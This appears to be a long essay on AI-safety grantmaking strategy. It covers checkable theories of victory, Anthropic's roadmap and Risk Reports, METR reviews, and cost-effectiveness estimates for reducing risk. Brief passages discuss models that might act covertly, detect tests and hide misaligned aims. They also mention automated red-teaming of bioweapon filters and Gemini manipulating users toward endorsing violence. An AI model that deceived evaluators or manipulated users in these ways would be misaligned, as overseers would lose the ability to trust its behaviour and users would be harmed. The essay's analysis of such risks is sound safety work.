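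Helping defenders can also conflict with limiting the spread of capable AI. A hospital or a small water company needs access to capable AI to find its own weaknesses, but an attacker could use the same model to find them first. OpenAI has attempted a compromise by vetting users of its biology model. This will protect people only to the extent that the company can tell defenders from attackers and that the organisations most in need of help get through the vetting.

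## Writing a strategy down so that others can check it

A funder that pays for alignment research assumes that researchers have time to finish it, while one that campaigns for a halt assumes that the United States and China will accept each other's inspectors. Unless the funder writes its assumption down, outsiders can't point out evidence against it. A statement such as "we support technical research so that AI benefits everyone" doesn't help them, because no event could show it to be wrong.

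### What to write down

A strategy that others can check needs a threat model, a safe outcome, a path to that outcome, the assumptions behind the path, the signs that an assumption has failed, and the author's plan if one does.

In a strategy of seeking an international halt, for example, the threat model is that a developer builds a system it cannot control. The safe outcome is that nobody trains models above a certain level until researchers know how to control them. The path is a treaty, a register of advanced chips and inspections of data centres. The strategy assumes, among other things, that dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips. A sign of failure would be a small group matching a recent leading model on hardware that inspectors would not notice. Supporters would then have to extend the inspections to smaller computers, lower the permitted level, or spend their money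 on something else.

The signs and the responses are the easiest parts to leave out. Somebody who has spent five years working on a treaty will be tempted to treat every setback as just a delay. This is harder to do if the strategy already includes a sign with a number and a date, written before the setback. A sign such as "We will reconsider if progress is disappointing" doesn't help, because the same person decides what counts as disappointing.

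### Theories of victory

Convergence Analysis, which compared a moratorium, an "AI leviathan" and defensive acceleration, also proposed criteria for judging any theory of victory. The outcome should be existentially secure, meaning that the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster stays negligible for a very long time. It should also leave humanity free to change its mind. The strategy should be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to voluntarily stop at once. It should include actions that somebody can take, which rules out hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier will stop AI progress. The theory should also be robust, meaning that it works in all plausible futures.

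The group's standard for security is an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year would amount to about a 63 per cent chance of failure over a century. Even an average of one failure per thousand years implies a chance of nearly 10 per cent per century, so the yearly risk has to keep falling. Nuclear deterrence doesn't meet the standard because it depends on leaders behaving rationally, even though no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

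Few grantees could meet this standard, and most shouldn't have to. A group that tests models for biological risks should be able to say which lasting outcomes its work would help bring about, but it need not explain how humanity will stay safe for a thousand years. Where no theory of victory is clearly best, Convergence Analysis suggests favouring work that supports several, such as raising public awareness of the risks from AI.

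The group thinks aiming for one good outcome is easier than avoiding many bad ones. It compares this to chess, where a beginner does better by learning a standard opening than by memorising every trap. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that chess players know their openings work because people have played them many times.

### Planning without a record

Some critics reject theories of victory for AI because strategists developed the concept by studying what had failed in earlier wars, and there is no earlier arrival of superintelligence to study. They see a theory of victory for AI as a guess that sounds authoritative because the concept comes from military planning.

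The first years of the nuclear age are a reasonable test of the objection, because people then had to plan for a weapon with almost no history. Shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States could use its temporary monopoly to make other countries disarm. He thought any wars this required would be brief. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war. He pointed out that no military leader had suggested the Soviet Union would surrender without a costly ground invasion, and that even victory would leave Western Europe in ruins. Russell's plan included a claim about how the fighting would go, so ordinary military knowledge was enough to find the weak step, even without a record of past nuclear wars.

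Einstein's own reasoning has held up less well. He argued for world government because he thought the alternatives, including a world of nuclear-armed states, would inevitably lead to a war that would destroy civilisation. That war has not happened, although this may be largely due to luck.

The lack of a track record is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that their theory will work, but the theory is still worth writing down because readers can spot implausible steps. Some steps also have precedents. Since the end of the Cold War, for example, states have mostly succeeded in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but have done worse at disarming, which is useful to know when drafting a treaty on chips. Nobody has comparable experience of controlling a machine that is cleverer than its makers.

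### Planning for several futures

Scenario planning means testing a strategy against several possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Convergence Analysis recommends it because forecasts about AI have been poor. According to one analysis, participants in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, specialists and skilled forecasters debated the risk from AI for months without their estimates converging.

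The planner starts with strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that determine which strategies would work. Common ones are how long it will take to develop transformative AI, how fast AI will then improve, and how hard alignment is. Suppose AGI might arrive in about five years, in about twenty, or not within any period that matters for planning. If alignment might also be easy, moderately hard or close to impossible, there are nine scenarios. A new research institute that needs ten years to produce results might be an excellent investment if AGI is twenty years away and alignment is moderately hard, but it's useless if AGI is five years away.

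It is important to consider the parameters together, because the best value for one can depend on another. Most people worried about AI would prefer AGI to arrive later, but if alignment turned out to be easy, an early arrival might be better because people would get the benefits sooner.

But the number of combinations grows very quickly. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law in which Hua and Belfield's parameters allowed 486 scenarios. They examined the parameters separately instead, so they could miss interactions between them. Kilian and colleagues' 14 parameters gave 15,116,544 scenarios. They surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce these to four, but the result can only be as good as the experts' forecasts. For a document that a busy board will read, two or three parameters are probably enough, provided the decision depends on them.

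A robust theory of victory may end up as a set of conditional plans, with one strategy if alignment is easy and another if it is hard. This is sensible, but a plan with a branch for every outcome can never be wrong. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Convergence Analysis uses as an example, comes close to this. It describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, the failure of Anthropic's safety techniques would be a key indicator that the problem is insoluble, and its methods for measuring safety would help to convince others. This is a real sign of failure, but it has no threshold, so a company that wants to carry on can always treat the latest failure as a problem to solve later. Anthropic would need to say how many failures, of what kind and by what date, would make it conclude that it was in a pessimistic scenario.

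### The challenge of 2022

In 2022 OpenAI published its plan for alignment, which was to use AI systems to help align more capable ones. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares disagreed with the plan but strongly supported the decision to publish it. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, wrote up their view in *A challenge for AGI organizations*, which called on Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans.

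Bensinger's main argument was that a plan forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place. People can then notice when two of them conflict, and see what else has to change when new information overturns one. If plans were public, organisations could also compete to have the most sensible one. Bensinger accepted that a plan might have several branches, and that a company might be vague about the steps that would help its rivals build more capable AI, but he wanted something more concrete than a promise to be conscientious once AGI exists.

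Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. MIRI had not shown either company a draft, and some readers thought it should have. One of these readers would have been very surprised to learn that the companies had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised to learn that they had no agreed document. A large research company does seem more likely to lack an agreed document than to lack ideas. Without one, though, outsiders have nothing to check, and colleagues may disagree for years without noticing.

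The opposing view is that plans made under this much uncertainty mislead people. Staff may keep pursuing a target after the reason for it has gone, and readers may assume that a precise date is based on knowledge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, provides some evidence for this. The first version, published in 2023, called for a sixfold margin of scale between a tested model and a dangerous one. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such margins confidently. It also reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. It concluded that it needed more flexibility.

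This is a strong argument against plans that nobody may revise. It's a weaker argument against writing plans down, since Anthropic could compare its practice with its policy only because the policy existed. The company found that the sixfold margin was a false assumption and said so publicly, which is roughly what Bensinger had hoped plans would make possible.

### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, dropping an earlier pledge to pause, and began publishing two new kinds of document. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for reducing risk, and its Risk Reports assess how dangerous its models are. Together they cover most of what a checkable strategy needs, but they don't describe the safe outcome the strategy is meant to reach.

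The roadmap is strongest on the steps Anthropic plans to take. The version of 19 October 2026 lists five goals with deadlines. By January 2027, Anthropic wants some investigations of attempted cyberattacks to need little or no human involvement. By then it also wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage or theft. By July 2027, it wants to have made most of a long list of security improvements. It also plans two policy proposals, one on giving outside evaluators deeper access and one on controlling the pace of AI development.

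Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals that the company has met, changed or abandoned, lets readers compare those goals with the results. In February the company had "moderate confidence" that it could build an automated system for finding ways around its filters against biological and chemical weapons. The system had to do at least as well as the hundreds of people in the company's bounty programme. By October the system had beaten the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons on the biological filters and matched it in the other. Anthropic judged the result itself, but against a standard it had published in advance.

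Anthropic has left itself leeway in other goals. One security project was supposed to include physical controls. Anthropic moved the deadline for the project's first phase from May to September, with a reasonable explanation, and then marked the project complete while acknowledging that it had not focused on the physical controls. The policy goal on the pace of development will count as met if Anthropic publishes either a proposal or an explanation of why it has none.

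The roadmap's only alignment goal was due on 1 October. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. It had also tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. On 19 October it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. It still promises to keep the public Constitution up to date, but the roadmap has no dated goal for making the models themselves safer.

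The roadmap's most important assumption is that AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the main security goal isn't due until July. The roadmap contains no commitment about what Anthropic would do if the capability arrived before that goal was met. It lists what the company wants to finish by next summer, but doesn't describe a lasting safe outcome that would allow the company to stop worrying.

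Anthropic can do more than its roadmap requires. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed training its next leading model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Supporters of flexibility can fairly cite this decision, but outsiders had no published rule from which to predict the delay, and they cannot know what would have made it longer.

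### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The Risk Reports cover threat models and assumptions more thoroughly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. It breaks the case on misalignment into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that hidden and widespread misalignment is very unlikely, and that if it exists, the company's defences are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

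This is much easier to criticise than a general assurance. Anthropic also lists ways it might be wrong, for example if models detect tests more often than it believes, or if their abilities change suddenly with scale. These possibilities would undermine several claims at once. A model that can act covertly and detect when it is being tested might hide both its abilities and its aims, so the tests that support the claim about hidden misalignment would also be weaker evidence.

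METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a gap in the February report's argument about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

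A threshold is useful only if people can agree when a model has crossed it. In April Anthropic had to clarify that its threshold for AI research referred to doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In May it revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the danger it had in mind. There may be good reasons for each change, but a warning system is weaker if the company can redefine its thresholds as its models approach them.

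The company's documents can also become inconsistent with each other. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The October roadmap still includes a passage from February that calls the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's models "very low". Written plans allow people to notice such inconsistencies, though somebody then has to correct them.

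A more serious failure involved the assumption that the filters were running, which hardly anyone would think to write down. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the August report, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The automated attacks on the filters could not have revealed this, because they measure how well a filter works when it is on. A regular count of conversations that reached a model without passing through a filter would have been a better sign of failure.

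### A worked example

Suppose a funder's whole strategy reads "we fund model evaluations". The threat model might be that a developer releases a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen. The safe outcome would then be that no developer releases such a model without working safeguards. Funding evaluations leads to that outcome only if at least five claims are true.

| Claim | Sign that it has failed | Response |
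|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluators can test a model before the developer decides to release it | Two releases go ahead before evaluators get the access they agreed | Fund only evaluators with guaranteed access, or campaign for a legal right to it |
| 2. The tests find a dangerous ability if the model has one | Evaluators miss an ability that a colleague has deliberately trained into a model | Pay for better tests before paying for more of them |
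| 3. The results reach somebody who can stop the release, in time and in enough detail | The board or regulator sees them after the release, or without the main evidence | Require a direct reporting line as a condition of the grant |
| 4. That person acts on a bad result | The developer releases the model unchanged, or relaxes its threshold | Move money towards regulation |
| 5. The action makes the world safer | A rival releases a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards within six months | Fund tests of the rival's models, or defences against pathogens |

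The numbers are only examples, but the funder has to choose some. It also has to decide who will check for the signs, because an evaluator that depends on the grant has little reason to report that its own work is no longer useful.

METR's experience with Anthropic shows that one of these claims can be true without another. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the assessment of automated research published two weeks later, METR received extensive non-public data, which is much closer to what the first claim requires.

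The third claim did less well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. The company's reason, that the information could help other developers move faster, is legitimate, and publishing the evidence might well have made the fifth claim less likely to hold. But legislators and rival researchers now have to take METR's word for the conclusions. A funder in this position could ask for a regulator to see the full evidence in confidence, which would help with the third claim without revealing the evidence to competitors.

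## Estimating whether a project helps, does nothing or harms

A proposal can have a clear threat model and sensible criteria for failure and still be a bad use of $1 million. The funder also needs to estimate how much risk the project would remove for the money, and whether it might add risk instead. Nobody can measure either directly, and the estimates can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

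### From a cause to a project

Open Philanthropy (2017), now called Coefficient Giving, looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable. A problem is important if solving it would do a lot of good, neglected if few people work on it and it gets little money, and tractable if extra work would make progress.

A funder can turn these criteria into a rough calculation for a single project. Suppose AI poses a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the field spends $500 million a year on reducing it, and every 1 per cent increase in spending removes 0.01 per cent of that risk. A $10 million project increases spending by 2 per cent, so it removes 0.02 per cent of the risk, or 0.001 percentage points.

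Surveys and accounts offer some support for the first two inputs. The third is invented, and the answer is proportional to it. The calculation also assumes the project is an average use of the field's money, although grantmakers read proposals because some are much better than others.

Neglectedness can also mislead grantmakers, because other funders may have turned a project down for good reasons. A regranter who gives away a private donor's money plays down this worry in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* (2026). In the regranter's experience, many of the best cheap projects go unfunded while large sums go to prestigious ones. A commenter replied that a grantmaker who seeks out neglected projects and ignores other people's judgement will make worse grants than expected, while one who defers too much will count the same opinions twice. Both could be right, and a grantmaker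 can often learn whether a project was turned down for good reasons by asking the funders who rejected it.

### Hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will each probably fail, in the hope that a few will succeed on a very large scale. A hits-based funder prefers a one-in-ten chance of saving 5,000 lives to the certainty of saving 400, because the gamble saves 500 on average. Such a funder has to put up with looking foolish, since ten independent grants with these odds have a 35 per cent chance of all failing.

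In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser gives an example of a hit. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the spread of its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his colleagues presented the task force's report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law that year to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

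The report must be one of the best grants ever made if it caused all that, but Muehlhauser also quotes Carter's recollection that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. The foundations may only have made the law better or quicker, though even that could have been worth far more than the report cost. There is also a selection problem, since people are more likely to remember a report that persuaded two senators than one that nobody read.

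### The price of a small reduction in risk

To compare projects of different sizes, some grantmakers estimate the cost of removing a fixed amount of risk, usually 0.01 percentage points. If $10 million lowers the risk by 0.001 points, as in the calculation above, removing 0.01 points costs $100 million. If that estimate of the reduction is ten times too high, $10 million removes only 0.0001 points, and removing 0.01 points costs $1 billion.

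Whether this matters depends on how much the funder is willing to pay. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) proposes two price thresholds for reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The lower threshold is about $5.4 million per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. At that price, the people trying to reduce existential risk could eliminate all of it with the money they had, so they should eagerly fund any project that cheap. The upper threshold is about $3 billion for the same reduction, based on the wages of an imaginary project that employs tens of millions of people for years or decades and removes a risk of 100 per cent. Any project more expensive than that is probably a waste.

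Prices of $100 million and $1 billion both fall between the thresholds, so neither is decisive. The analysis also predates its publication by several years. The lower threshold rises with the amount of money available, so the wealth AI has created since the analysis would raise it.

NunoSempere also estimated how much AI safety research has cost so far per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. The estimate assumes that the field has 300 to 10,000 people, that each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and that together they have removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of risk. The result is a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. The top is nearly 700 times the bottom, mostly because nobody knows how much risk the field has removed.

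Another way to set a price is to ask what safety is worth to the people who get it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reasons that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. At that rate, avoiding 0.01 percentage points of risk is worth $1,000 each, or about $340 billion for the population of the United States, so even the $1 billion project is worth far more than it costs. This is a good argument for society to spend more on AI safety, and Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, if the spending is effective enough. But it doesn't help a funder choose between projects, because nearly every project that works at all would pass. NunoSempere points out that somebody who would pay $6,000 for good headphones should still buy the $500 pair.

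Even sourced inputs can be badly wrong. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, estimated that a new graduate who goes into safety research does as much good as someone who gives $5.1 million a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cheap ways to save lives. The calculation used a 0.75 per cent chance of AI catastrophe, which Hazem attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A month later, a member of the group pointed out that its published figure was 25 per cent. Hazem added a correction and said he had probably failed to check a number that an AI model had found for him.

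The published input was therefore 33 times lower than the figure in its source, a mistake that a reader could find by comparing the two. Hazem also assumed that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5 per cent. This number came from a comment on an internet forum, and he said openly that he was making it up, so there is no source that could prove it wrong.

### When success might do harm

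Hazem's model also left out the possibility that safety research does net harm, which Michael Dickens, a commenter, called the biggest thing missing. In the model, a researcher's impact could be large or very small, but never negative.

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action would do good or harm if it succeeded. Muehlhauser found it more often in work on AI policy than in technical alignment research. Tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk, or it might allow countries with lower safety standards to take the lead. Faster AI progress might make politics less bitter by increasing economic growth, but it might also leave too little time to make AI safe.

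In his example, a $1 million grant has a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If the grant instead has a 40 per cent chance of doing nothing, a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. The first two rows of the table are his, and the others continue the series.

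| Chance of no effect | Chance of +100 | Chance of −100 | Expected value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 0 | No price buys a benefit |

The grant in the second row is twice as likely to help as to harm, but a funder that wants one unit of benefit per $40,000 should still reject it.

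Hits-based giving tolerates failure much better than harm. If nine grants achieve nothing and one produces 1,000 units of benefit, the net benefit is 1,000 units. If one of the nine instead does 1,000 units of harm, the net benefit is zero.

Yudkowsky went further in a comment on Hazem's post, arguing that in AI safety all the difficulty lies in making the effect positive, and that even worthless research does harm because it distracts people. If he is right, every failure does some harm. But in Muehlhauser's first case, if each failure did 10 units of harm, the grant's value would only fall from 40 units to 34. Each failure would have to do about 67 units of harm to cancel the benefit, which seems like more than a few worthless papers would do.

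Muehlhauser responded to sign uncertainty by favouring four kinds of work. He funded research into how AI might develop and which policy goals would help. He also supported a few goals that Open Philanthropy already believed in, such as better methods for making sure that advanced AI systems are reliable. The other two kinds were field-building, including scholarships, and advice to governments. Much of this work builds knowledge or develops capable people before anyone commits to a particular law, which is sensible when the law's effect is unclear. But Muehlhauser acknowledges that even the work he admires typically carries some sign uncertainty.

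The size of the possible harm matters as much as its probability. Believers in hits-based giving think that the best projects do many times more good than ordinary ones. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020) that the usual reasons for thinking so also suggest that the worst projects do many times more harm than moderately bad ones. For example, a project with enough influence to greatly improve a government's policy could also make it much worse. If 99 projects each do one unit of good and the hundredth does 200 units of harm, together they do more harm than good.

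This shows that a funder can't judge a kind of work by its best example or by how often it goes well, though it doesn't show how common such disasters are.

### Safety research that helps the developers

Dickens believes that much past safety research did harm by helping companies turn AI into products, which sped up its development. For example, a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. He would have preferred more theoretical work with no immediate commercial use. NunoSempere worries that the AI safety community drew attention to how powerful AI could become, including from people who didn't care about the danger.

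NunoSempere considers three replies. A funder can stick to research that seems safe, or accept that some grants will turn out badly and lower its estimates to account for them. It can also argue that the damage is already done. This last reply is convincing about publicity, because investors who value AI companies in the trillions already know that AI is powerful without hearing it from safety researchers. It doesn't answer Dickens, because a method that makes models more useful can still speed up AI development.

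NunoSempere suggests interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, as an example of research with little potential for harm. The regranter calls the field ["mostly harmful to fund"] and thinks researchers will understand models well enough to make them dangerously capable before they understand them well enough to align them. This is possible, but the regranter names no interpretability result that has made a model more capable, and NunoSempere gives no evidence that the research is safe. A funder could start by checking what developers have used the field's main results for.

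The regranter also refuses to fund most evaluations, on the grounds that they can warn people about a misaligned superintelligence but can't fix it, that models may recognise they are being tested, and that the field already has too much money. According to the post, evaluations also have "notable capabilities externalities", meaning that they help developers build more capable models. This is plausible, because developers need to measure an ability in order to improve it.

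Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) argues the opposite. It says governments have gained powers over AI that they lack the staff and methods to use, so outside evaluators have to help. FAR.AI, a research group that Founders Pledge has given $500,000, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence even though it refused direct requests to do so. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge is defending its own grants, but the change to Gemini is specific and affects a widely used product.

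The change would also matter little if a misaligned superintelligence were about to kill everyone, as the regranter expects by default. But the regranter puts the combined existential risk from all other AI dangers, including engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, in the low tens of per cent. If that risk is 20 per cent, evaluations that removed one-thousandth of it would reduce it by 0.02 percentage points, twice the 0.01-point reduction that funders debate paying hundreds of millions of dollars for. The case against evaluations therefore holds only if their harmful side effects are larger than that, and the post contains no estimate of them.

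### The OpenAI grant of 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a small non-profit, to spend over three years as it saw fit. In return Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and another director oversaw its safety work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", more than on what the money would pay for.

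Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be far more influential than any group working only on safety. A funder with a board seat could encourage alignment research, meet leading scientists and respond to unpredictable events. The forecast of OpenAI's importance was very accurate, but it doesn't show whether the grant did good, because OpenAI's success increased both the harm it could do and the value of influencing it.

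The published case leaves out an obvious possible harm. Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI, but did not discuss whether supporting it might speed up a dangerous technology. Its staff may have considered this, since they wrote that explaining their full thinking would be prohibitively difficult. Their judgement also depended heavily on technical advisers, two of whom, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed this, along with Karnofsky's engagement to Amodei's sister, so readers could at least take these ties into account.

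Critics say that the grant helped to start the current AI race. They worry more about the endorsement, which may have encouraged talented people who cared about safety to work at OpenAI, than about the $30 million, which OpenAI could probably have found elsewhere. Defenders answer that those people also did safety research and gained influence, and that a board seat at such an important company was well worth the money. Karnofsky later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, but that OpenAI had set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place.

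The evidence that the grant brought lasting influence has since weakened. In 2023 one defender thought that the computing power OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team already justified the grant, but the company reportedly broke that promise. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he was soon running the company again, which suggests that a board seat gave less influence than it appeared to in 2017. None of this proves that the grant did harm. Judging whether it did would require knowing how quickly and how carefully OpenAI's rivals would have moved without the grant.

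### Which numbers to trust

The most reliable parts of an estimate are the project's costs and direct results, though even these need a comparison. MATS knows how many of its alumni work in AI safety, but not how many would have done so anyway. NunoSempere suggests comparing the applicants a programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If 80 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second end up in the field, the programme has added about ten researchers for every hundred it trained.

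Comparisons between similar projects are also more reliable than estimates of either project's total effect. If one programme adds a researcher for $50,000 and another adds an equally good one for $150,000, the first is three times as cost-effective however much risk a researcher removes, because that unknown amount is the same for both. But if researchers do harm on balance, the cheaper programme does three times as much harm per dollar.

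An estimate of the total risk that a project removes is much weaker. It can rule out a project that would be poor value even on generous assumptions, and it shows which assumption affects the result most. It can't justify choosing a project at $100 million per 0.01 points of risk removed over a different kind of project at $200 million, because either number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

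The chance of harm is no easier to estimate, but leaving it out treats it as zero. Dickens advises people not to start a career in AI safety until they can explain why past safety work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it. A funder could ask the same of its applicants. Anyone who objects to a project because it might do harm should also explain how the harm would happen. The regranter suspects that AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it has the wrong goals, may "backfire horribly", but has not yet written up how, so nobody can check the claim or design a project to avoid the problem.

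Once both sides have described how the harm would happen, the funder can see how much the grant's value depends on the chance of harm. Muehlhauser's grant is worth 20 units if that chance is 20 per cent and nothing if it is 40 per cent. A funder that can't tell which figure is closer should find out more about the harm before refining its estimate of the benefit.

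## Spreading the money or concentrating it

A funder that has estimated what each project might achieve still has to decide whether to put all its money into the best one. Alignment research might look more promising than a campaign to slow AI development, but the campaign could still be worth supporting in case the research fails. Whether to pay for both depends more on how much good the last dollar spent on each would do than on how unsure the funder is.

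### Research or a slowdown

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder has 100 units of money to spend. It thinks there is a 60% chance that technical research will work, because alignment is solvable in the time available, and a 40% chance that only a slowdown would help. In either case, the good done is the square root of the money spent on the right strategy, so quadrupling that money from 25 units to 100 only doubles the good, from 5 units to 10.

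If the funder spends x on research and the rest on the slowdown, it can expect 0.6√x + 0.4√(100 − x). An extra unit of money adds about 0.3/√x when spent on research and 0.2/√(100 − x) when spent on the slowdown. The funder should move money towards whichever is larger, so the two are equal at the best split. That happens when research gets 2.25 times as much as the slowdown, or about 69 to 31. The funder then expects 7.2, compared with 6.0 from research alone. An even split would give 7.1, so supporting both strategies matters much more here than getting the proportions right.

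Now suppose that returns are linear, so that every unit of money does as much good as the one before. Funding research alone is then worth 60 and the 69–31 split only 54, although the funder is just as unsure as before. So uncertainty alone doesn't justify spreading the money. There also have to be diminishing returns, or some other benefit from having more than one strategy.

| Research | Slowdown | Square-root returns | Linear returns | Square-root returns, but research cancels slowdown |
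|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 6.0 | 60 | 6.0 |
| 69 | 31 | 7.2 | 54 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 50 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 100 | 4.0 | 40 | 4.0 |

The last column assumes that each unit spent on research cancels one unit spent on the slowdown, perhaps because the research helps companies sell more capable models. In that case, no split beats research alone. If each unit of research cancelled only half a unit of the slowdown, the best split would be 40 for research and 60 for the slowdown, worth 6.3. A funder that supports two conflicting strategies therefore needs some idea of how much they conflict.

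Confidence in one strategy is also a reason to concentrate the money. If the funder were 95 per cent sure that research was the right strategy, the best split would give research more than 99 of the 100 units, even with square-root returns. Another reason is that some projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. If a research institute and a treaty campaign each needed 60 units to achieve anything, an even split would waste the whole budget.

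The best split for a single funder can also differ from the best split for the field. Suppose others have already put 90 units into research and 10 into the slowdown. The next unit would do twice as much good in the slowdown, even though research is still more likely to be the right strategy. A new funder with 30 units should give them all to the slowdown, which would bring the field's totals to 90 and 40, the best proportions. A small donor may therefore have good reason to fund only one strategy, because doing so can move the field towards its best split between the two.

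### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy had to make a similar choice between whole causes, such as AI risk, global health and farm animal welfare. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. People with different worldviews may disagree about facts, about morality, or about how to reason when they are unsure of both. Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources behind every worldview the funder finds highly plausible, though not necessarily in equal shares.

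Karnofsky began with the case against spreading the money. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages spared over 200 hens per dollar, which Karnofsky treated as worth about 100 years of hen life. On these figures, the campaigns are about 10,000 times better than the charity if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and worthless if hens don't suffer in a way that matters. Hardly any view in between makes the two about equally good. A funder that wants to do the most good on average might then back the campaigns even if it gave the first view only a 1 per cent chance of being right, because it would still expect them to do about 100 times as much good as the charity.

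Karnofsky accepted that a funder should aim for the most good on average, because a philanthropist whose grants fail doesn't go bankrupt as an investor might. But he distrusted such calculations, and he thought the plausible worldviews were of roughly similar value. He also guessed that once a cause like AI risk was receiving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. If good grew with the square root of spending, it would do 3.2 times as much, so his guess gives an even stronger reason to spread the money. In the example above, it would change the best split to about 64 to 36.

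Karnofsky imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in any other, an even spread does 14 units. Putting everything into the best worldview does only 10, because ten times the money only doubles the 5. The answer reverses once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. At a factor of 100 or 10,000, concentrating the money does more good despite diminishing returns. The conclusion therefore depends on Karnofsky's judgement that the worldviews are roughly comparable, and he admitted that the kind of uncertainty he was describing was difficult to model formally.

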